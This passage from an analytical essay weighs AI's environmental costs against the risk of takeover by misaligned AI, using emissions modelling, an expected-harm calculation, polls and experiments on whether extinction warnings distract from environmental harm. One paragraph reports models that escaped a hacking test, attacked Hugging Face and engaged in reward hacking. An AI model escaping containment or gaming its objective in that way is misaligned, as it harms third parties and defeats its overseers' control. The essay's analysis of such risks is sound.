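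The political tools also have problems. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that carbon pricing has been hard to enact and that many existing schemes do little because they have so many loopholes. Nelder (2026), in *NN#3*, complains that data centres in the United States now get approval on vague claims of an emergency, without going through the utility planning proceedings where consumer advocates can press for renewable power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) finds that policy has lagged behind the industry's growth, though regulators are paying more attention. One panellist in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues wrote that regulators still have to decide how to handle construction and the environmental effects of AI's whole life cycle.

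A defender can reply that these are failures of political will, and that an alignment researcher has no special talent for fixing them. That's a good reason not to move alignment researchers into energy policy, but it doesn't show that the harm is minor. It may even give donors a reason to favor environmental work, because money does more good where the remedy already works. 80,000 Hours concedes that climate change is plausibly more tractable than some of its top problems, but ranks it lower because it thinks the differences in scale and neglectedness matter more.

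### What safety specialists know

Most AI safety specialists trained in computer science, mathematics or philosophy, so they have little to contribute on aquifers or transformer stations. It seems sensible to leave those subjects to hydrologists and engineers.

But the field has already acquired expertise in biological weapons, mental health and international law, none of which a machine learning degree teaches. Funders that can hire virologists can also hire grid engineers. And if the specialists don't know much about environmental harm, their opinion that it is minor deserves less weight than their opinion about misalignment.

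Some sympathetic critics think the omission damages safety research. Safety plans tend to depend on working institutions, reliable power and intact supply chains. The critics ask what happens to those plans if droughts, metal shortages and a less stable climate put governments under severe strain. For example, two countries might agree to inspect each other's AI laboratories, then stop cooperating during a dispute over water. The critics also want someone to calculate whether mines can supply both AI and the switch to clean energy. They attribute the omission to the way researchers are trained, not to bad faith.

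The point about unstable governments seems right, and safety researchers could study it without becoming climate scientists. But it does little to raise the ranking of AI's own environmental costs. Most of the instability would exist without AI, so cutting data centre emissions would hardly make the world more stable. The question about metals could matter more, but the critics admit that nobody has done the calculation.

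### Whether AI will cut emissions

The IEA argued in April 2025 that existing uses of AI could prevent far more emissions than data centres cause. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq reached a similar conclusion that June, according to *‘Just an unbelievable amount of pollution’*. They modelled AI that helps grids absorb wind and solar power, improves car batteries, finds proteins that imitate meat, and nudges people towards greener choices. The IEA warns that the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads to greater consumption, could undo some of these savings.

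Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, reach the opposite conclusion. They added AI to DICE, a well-known model of how the economy and climate affect each other. In one version of the model, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and in the other it resembles a new industrial revolution.

| | No AI | AI like earlier IT | AI like an industrial revolution |
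|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person by 2100 | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |

The model includes AI's help in cutting emissions, but the added emissions from more computing and a larger economy outweigh it. To offset them, AI would have to reduce the carbon intensity of the whole economy by 28% in the modest version and 90% in the dramatic one.

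These results assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises 2.5% a year. Under that policy, warming would reach about 3.4°C by 2100 even without AI, compared with the 2.7°C that 80,000 Hours gives for current policies. Ye and colleagues find that with the best possible carbon tax, climate costs take less than 4% of AI's gains in the modest version and just over 1% in the dramatic one, so climate policy matters much more than whether AI itself is clean.

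Other critics doubt that a shortage of inventions is holding back clean energy. Elsayed-Ali (2025) points out that many of the technologies needed for net zero already exist, and that conflicting political and financial interests keep countries from using them. ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards, says AI can never be a "climate solution" if it runs on fossil fuels and helps companies extract oil and gas.

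Some effective altruists go much further than the IEA and suggest that even someone who cared only about the climate should accept a decade of doubled American emissions in exchange for highly advanced AI, because the AI would make cutting emissions so much easier. That only works if the AI does what people want, so it is an odd argument for anyone who expects AI to escape human control and take over.

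### An expected-harm example

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. All the numbers in this example are invented, except the world's population.

Suppose AI's environmental costs are certain to cause 1 million early deaths this century. That figure is probably too high. In one projection that 80,000 Hours cites, climate change causes 83 million deaths by 2100 if the planet warms by 4.1°C. If AI were responsible for 0.5% of those, it would cause 415,000.

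Suppose also that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill all 8 billion people alive and prevent 1 trillion future people from ever existing. Let *p* be the probability of a takeover and *w* the weight given to a future person, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (the same as someone alive today). The expected harm from a takeover is then:

*p* × (8 billion + *w* × 1 trillion)

The ranking flips where this equals 1 million.

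| Weight on each future person | Lives at stake, after weighting | Takeover ranks first if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% | 18 billion | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10% | 108 billion | 1 in 108,000 |
| 100% | 1,008 billion | about 1 in 1 million |

Someone who puts the probability of a takeover at 1% and gives no weight to future people still expects 80 million deaths from it, 80 times as many as from AI's environmental costs. At that probability, safety specialists can reach their ranking without caring about distant generations, although people often assume that such concern is their only reason. To reverse the ranking, AI's environmental costs would have to cause more than 80 million deaths, close to the number the projection attributes to 4.1°C of warming from every source.

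The weight given to future people matters more for sceptics. A sceptic who puts the probability of a takeover at 1 in 100,000 gets an expected toll of 80,000 people alive today, and so ranks environmental costs first. The order reverses if the sceptic gives each future person a weight of more than about 9%.

Carbon dioxide also harms people who aren't born yet. If AI's emissions killed another 10 million people after 2100 and those deaths counted fully, the threshold in the bottom row would rise from about 1 in 1 million to about 1 in 92,000. Someone might also give extra weight to environmental deaths because the victims did little to cause them. Counting each of the original million deaths ten times would raise the threshold in the top row to 1 in 800.

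A war that killed 100 million people would need a probability above 1% to outrank the environmental costs. Giving more weight to future people wouldn't change that threshold much, because the survivors would go on having children. Counting only people alive now, a permanent world dictatorship that took away a tenth of the value of everyone's life would be as bad as 800 million deaths, so it would need a probability above 1 in 800. Giving more weight to future people would lower that threshold a lot, because they would have to live under the dictatorship too.

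Many people are uneasy about multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers. If the chance of an AI takeover were tiny, nobody could tell whether it was one in a million or one in a billion, and it would be reasonable not to let such a guess outweigh a million certain deaths. But this objection doesn't apply to someone who estimates the chance at 1%, let alone to Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates it at 10% to 20%.

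A funder also needs to know how much of each harm the money would prevent. Suppose $100 million spent on an environmental project would prevent 1% of the environmental deaths, or 10,000, while the same amount spent on alignment would remove only a ten-thousandth of a 1% takeover risk. If only people alive today count, the alignment project would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so the environmental project would be better even though the takeover is 80 times worse in expectation. With a 10% weight on future people, the alignment project would be worth 108,000 lives, making it much better than the environmental project.

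### The case for putting the environment first

In September 2026, the news outlet Zeteo published two opposing essays. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that AI might kill everyone. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, replied that the greater threat is environmental and comes from AI companies themselves.

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the case in more detail. They consider any rational estimate of the risk of an AI apocalypse "minuscule", because the risk depends on companies soon building artificial general intelligence (AGI). A paper by Alan Chan and others, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that superhuman AI will quickly follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could stall for lack of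 data, better hardware or some new discovery in cognitive science. They argue that no one can give a precise route to AGI, and that if people don't know how to build something more intelligent than themselves, there is no reason to expect their machines to work it out.

The race to build AGI uses more and more electricity. Hattiangadi and colleagues expect fossil fuels to supply most of the extra power, and fear this will hasten a climate tipping point, which they regard as an existential risk in its own right. They say the world must cut emissions by 18% before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe.

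Hattiangadi and colleagues also reject the idea that AI has already "gone rogue". In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI, which had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. They describe the models' behaviour as reward hacking, which even robot vacuum cleaners do, rather than deliberate disobedience.

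They are right that talk of rogue agents can shift blame away from a careless company. But a system can do damage without having intentions, and safety researchers have listed reward hacking as a problem since 2016. If a leading company fails to contain its models during a test, that is a reason to worry about more capable ones, whoever is to blame.

Their estimate of the risk is less convincing. They show that the arrival of AGI is uncertain, but justifying a minuscule probability would require strong evidence that it won't arrive. People can also build a machine that outperforms them without understanding exactly how it will do so. Developers train models by trial and error, and chess programs now beat the people who wrote them. Even Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI will be easy to control, put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%, according to 80,000 Hours.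 That is 80 times the threshold in the worked example, even with no weight on future people.

Hattiangadi and colleagues compare the whole risk from AGI with a climate catastrophe to which AI contributes only a little. An 18% cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions would be about 7.5 billion tonnes a year, and AI's projected emissions in 2030, about 200 million tonnes, are less than 3% of that. Their ranking therefore holds only if the risk from AGI really is minuscule. Their scepticism about AGI also does not apply to authoritarian or military use, since a police state can run face recognition with existing AI.

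Members of the effective altruism movement have debated a simpler version of the claim, that AI's emissions should take priority over AI governance for the next decade. Supporters started from Emma Strubell's 2019 estimate that developing one language model emitted about five times as much carbon dioxide as a car does in its lifetime. Opponents replied that the figure came from an automated search for new model designs, which few developers need to run, and that comparing one model with one car means little without knowing how many there are of each. These replies hold up well. If a car emits about 4 tonnes a year, AI's emissions in 2025 matched those of roughly 16 million cars, and the world has more than a billion cars.

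Today's share could be a poor guide to the future if AI keeps growing. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede (2026) modelled the emissions from running AI data centres and making their equipment. In the worst of the growth scenarios the industry promotes, AI would use up the world's entire carbon dioxide budget for 2040. Vanderbauwhede adds that power companies are keeping fossil fuel plants open because they expect demand from AI, and will want to sell that electricity even if the demand never comes.

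Forecasts of this kind have been too high before. EPIC's joint statement warned that data centres could use more than 1,000 TWh by 2026, but the IEA now expects them to reach about that level in 2030. Still, anyone who thinks AI will transform the economy should take the growth argument seriously. In the industrial revolution scenario modelled by Ye and colleagues, computing adds 40 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2100, about as much as the world emits now. Safety specialists also fear a takeover most in that kind of future. Sceptics who dismiss advanced AI as hype find it harder to explain why demand for computing would keep growing for decades.

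Global totals also don't show who is harmed. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, McKibben calls Elon Musk's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis a "superpolluter" and says the small gas turbines that data centre developers are buying are comparatively dirty. *Expert Assessment* (2025) finds that AI's environmental harms follow older patterns of environmental injustice, though it says these harms are difficult to measure beyond case studies.

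80,000 Hours says that its rankings count total welfare and leave out justice. A company may owe clean air to a family living next to the turbines, even though AI causes only 0.16% of the world's emissions and the same money would save more lives elsewhere. A better expected-harm calculation would do less to answer this objection than any of the others.

Campaigners on AI's environmental costs and campaigners on AI safety both blame the race between companies to build AI. *Environmental impact of AI*, published by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, describes a cycle in which companies use their profits to build data centres, use the data centres to automate more work, and make more profit. The page's figure of "billions of tons" of carbon dioxide from data centres is more than ten times too high if it is annual, but the cycle is real enough.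 However, a shared cause doesn't make two harms equally important. Speeding burns more petrol and also makes a fatal crash more likely, and most people would worry more about the crash.

### Disagreements about facts and values

The probability of a takeover is a question of fact, though nobody can measure it yet. Other factual questions are how much computing will grow, how much gas developers will burn, and whether AI will save more emissions than it causes. Better data would especially help answer the environmental questions. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) argues that companies disclose so little that rough estimates become myths through repetition, and that companies then disclose even less because the myths make them look bad.

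How much future people count and whether an unjust harm is worse than an equally large accident are questions of values, which measurements of data centres can't settle. People also differ over how to act on weak evidence. Some will always put a harm they can see ahead of one they can only argue for, while others think this leads to preparing too late.

Disagreements about neglectedness and tractability are partly about facts and partly about values. Economists can count the money spent on climate change, but how narrowly to define the problem depends on what a person cares about.

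The dispute over Hattiangadi and colleagues' article is mostly factual. If they came to think a takeover had a 5% chance, they would have little reason to keep their ranking, and a safety specialist who came to think the chance was one in a billion would have little reason to keep working on alignment. The dispute with residents of Memphis is mostly about values, and could continue even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

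### Slower scaling as a shared policy

People can support slowing AI development for different reasons. The proposed AI Data Center Moratorium Act would pause construction of AI data centres in the United States until there are safeguards, according to Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents another proposal, the Limits to AI Act, as a way to limit threats to humanity and the natural world.

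The two camps already borrow each other's arguments. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, quoting their own safety pledges (Stanciuc, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, 2026). Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) urges the left not to dismiss such warnings as marketing. In November, Schlosberg and Jones wrote for the environmental group Food & Water Watch that AI threatens the economy, democracy and the planet (*It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, 2026). PauseAI suggests joint protests with climate activists at data centres.

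Some effective altruists think an alliance between AI safety and the climate movement would backfire. The American climate movement is close to the Democratic Party, so they fear an alliance would make AI safety a partisan cause. They also expect governments to override environmental objections if advanced AI looks valuable enough. Supporters reply that climate action is popular, and that a voter who finds superintelligence far-fetched may still object to a gas plant next door. Both sides could be right, since an alliance might help in local planning disputes but make it harder to win votes in Congress.

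The two camps' interests also diverge on specific measures. More efficient chips reduce the emissions from each task, but they let a developer train a more powerful model with the same electricity. Supplying every data centre with clean power would satisfy many environmentalists but do nothing about alignment. A moratorium on new buildings would protect local water supplies, but companies could keep training better models in the buildings they already have. If the moratorium applied in only one country, some construction might move to places with dirtier grids.

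Requiring each data centre to report its electricity use would cause fewer conflicts. Climate researchers would no longer have to guess at emissions, and safety regulators could estimate how much computing power a company has and where it might be training a very large model.

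## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from environmental harm

Critics of AI safety often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, including harm from data centres. The best experiment on this question found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people less worried about AI's present harms. Americans also became more worried about AI's environmental impact during a year when warnings of catastrophe were common. But nobody seems to have tested whether these warnings take up legislators' time or research money that would otherwise go towards addressing environmental harm.

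### The charge

Soon after the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from environmental harm. They said attention is scarce because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and money goes to whatever society treats as a priority. Their example was asteroid deflection, which gets little money because problems such as climate change are more pressing. They also feared that rules designed for a rogue superintelligence would suit present problems badly. Restricting the open release of models might help contain a dangerous system, but it could also make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

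Some critics who say warnings of AI catastrophe distract from other harms listed the neglected harms as jobs, cybersecurity, privacy, biased decisions and misuse by authoritarian governments, and elsewhere added military misuse, but they did not include data centres. They wrote that people must take concerns about AI's carbon footprint seriously because climate change threatens civilisation, but they called AI's emissions "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole. They counted climate change among the problems outside AI that might lose attention. The UK House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from near-term security risks, which, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, include cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. If attention shifted away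 from catastrophe as these critics want, data centres might receive very little of it.

*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) counts data centres among those harms. The article appeared in The Intercept on 14 September, just after several technology executives had called for a slowdown. The week before, according to *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026), the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Lennard calls such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", and finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines.

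The claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from environmental harm is partly an accusation about motives, but motives don't show whether the warnings distract people. An executive could try to distract the public and fail, or could sincerely fear extinction and distract people by accident. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps and argues that each needs evidence. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, critics would still have to show that the money distracts anyone from present harms. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well be a distraction.

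Some people also complain that warnings about AI draw attention away from climate change as a whole, while others complain that climate change draws attention away from the dangers of AI. Prideaux (2026), in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, describes neighbours excitedly discussing a 10% chance of extinction from AI after catastrophic floods in Nepal had faded from the headlines. The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) complained that the press ran 156 articles on hosepipe bans around the time it barely mentioned a Russian drone that chose its own target and killed three civilians. Each writer noticed the neglect of the subject they cared about, so neither anecdote is strong evidence.

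### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

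The extinction stories raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same stories affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Question about immediate harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
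| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How big would the impact be? (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six results, the drop of 0.42 in May, supports the charge. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the May drop narrowly missed significance. The larger June experiment then found a slight rise. Its published P value suggests a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The February increase of 0.18, which is evidence against the charge, is the only result in the table that remained clearly significant after the correction.

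The harms Hoes and Gilardi name in the article are bias, misinformation, job losses and other ethical problems, and they give no separate result for the environment. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), Gilardi had earlier helped write a typology that counts AI's environmental effects among its immediate risks. Warnings of catastrophe may therefore affect worry about data centres in the same way as worry about bias, but the experiments don't show that they do.

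People can also rate every danger a 9 out of 10 without giving anything up. The criticism is that warnings of catastrophe take up scarce attention, so a better test would make people trade one concern against another. The researchers did ask some participants to rank AI's effects, judge the importance of other social issues and sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article doesn't report those results. Reading five headlines once is also a weaker exposure than hearing months of warnings from famous scientists.

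*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary that defends concern about existential risk, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

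### Searches, laws and grants in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher looked for evidence that the extinction warnings of that spring had drawn attention away from other concerns. The researcher acknowledged being closer to the safety camp than to its critics, and considered each piece of evidence weak on its own.

One statistical model of Google searches covered 14 topics, none of which concerned energy, water or emissions. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the numbers normally vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about lethal autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation after the spring, but talk of extinction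 didn't account for the fall in the model.

The evidence on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, so the warnings hadn't pushed those off the agenda. President Trump later rescinded the order. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That may be true, but they might also have given that reason if warnings of catastrophe had drawn their attention away from present harms.

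Critics of extinction warnings were still raising money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. But grants can take many months to approve, so a shift in funders' interests might not have shown up yet. A larger grant to study biased software is also weak evidence about funding for research on data centres.

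### What the news media report

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the dangers mentioned in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries. The articles, dated January 2022 to October 2024, all reported some negative impact of AI. About half (50.6%) covered social risks such as job losses and election manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal matters and rights. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% and environmental risks in 1.86%.

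Extinction and loss of control therefore got about four times as much coverage as the environment, but they appear to have displaced little environmental coverage. If editors had replaced every article that mentioned existential risk with a typical article about AI's other dangers, environmental risks would have appeared in at most 2.0% of articles instead of 1.86%. Articles about jobs, elections and privacy hardly mentioned the environment either, and they made up far more of the coverage.

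Right-wing outlets covered existential risk more than left-wing outlets did (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and the environment less (0.7% against 2.4%). This seems more likely to be because right-wing outlets care less about environmental stories than because one subject displaced the other, though the figures fit both explanations.

The counts are approximate. An AI model sorted the articles, and in a test on 1,060 summaries it put 14.6% in a clearly wrong category. The researchers also couldn't retrieve articles behind paywalls. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same team, used a different list of risks and found that 37.3% of American articles covered "socioeconomic and environmental" ones. That category also includes inequality and economic effects, so the figure doesn't show that the environment gets a lot of coverage. Both samples end in October 2024, before the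 2026 arguments over data centres.

### Public concern in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025 (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). The figures come from a poll of 3,424 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute. Concern rose most among people aged 18 to 29, from 38% to 60%. The share who think AI will do the environment more harm than good rose from 33% to 47%. Only about 3 in 10 were as concerned about meat production or air travel (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*).

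Other polls from 2026 found similar attitudes. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built locally. In *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), Pew reported that the share calling data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in August.

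None of these polls can show whether the September warnings drew attention away from environmental harm, because they were conducted earlier. The AP-NORC results came out on 16 September, four days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, but the interviews took place in July. Pew finished its survey on 9 August.

The growth in environmental concern offers a little evidence about the effect of warnings published before Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) summarises two works from 2025, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as predicting that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Environmental concern still grew by 12 percentage points, so these warnings didn't stop it from growing.

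Warnings of catastrophe could still have slowed the growth of concern about AI's environmental harm. If concern would have reached 60% in a year without any talk of extinction, the poll's 53% would mean the warnings had lowered it by 7 points. The warnings could also have increased concern, since frightening stories about AI might make people suspicious of everything connected with it, including data centres. A national poll can't settle which happened, because it doesn't measure what concern would have been without the warnings.

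Other changes during the year could have raised environmental concern whether or not anyone was talking about extinction. Protests against data centres spread, and some state and local politicians spoke out against the facilities while President Trump supported them. Party politics probably mattered a good deal, because the share of Democrats who were highly concerned rose from about half to about two thirds, and they account for much of the national increase.

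The warnings may also influence the public less than their critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Plans for a local data centre are similarly close to people's daily lives.

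The warnings of September 2026 were more prominent than most, though, and may have had a larger effect. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) reported in October that AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". AI's demand for energy was still part of that conversation. *World leaders in New York to grapple with climate* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reported that experts and activists expected it to be one of two new forces changing the discussion at New York's Climate Week, about a week after the warnings. But people who attend a climate conference are less likely than most to forget about energy.

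### Legislators' time and research money

The claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from environmental harm is most plausible for policymakers, because committees have limited time for hearings, while the public can more easily worry about both problems. That part of the claim is untested. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms, including environmental ones. The removal of the environmental chapter from the International AI Safety Report in 2026 may be an example, but it doesn't show that any government did less about data centres.

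A proper test would track what legislators did. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI in a year and spends four of them on loss of control. The warnings drew attention away from environmental harm only if some of those four would otherwise have been about data centres, rather than deepfakes or competition with China. Researchers could compare committee calendars before and after September 2026, with a control group of committees that had little reason to react to the warnings. They would also have to look at local and state officials, who make many of the decisions about where data centres go and how they get their power, and who may have no role in controlling superintelligence anyway.

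The same reasoning applies to research money. A grant to study deception in language models displaces research on data centers' use of cooling water only if the funder would otherwise have paid for that research. A foundation set up to prevent human extinction probably wouldn't have, but a government science agency with a fixed budget for AI research might have, so its grant records would be a better place to look for evidence of displacement.
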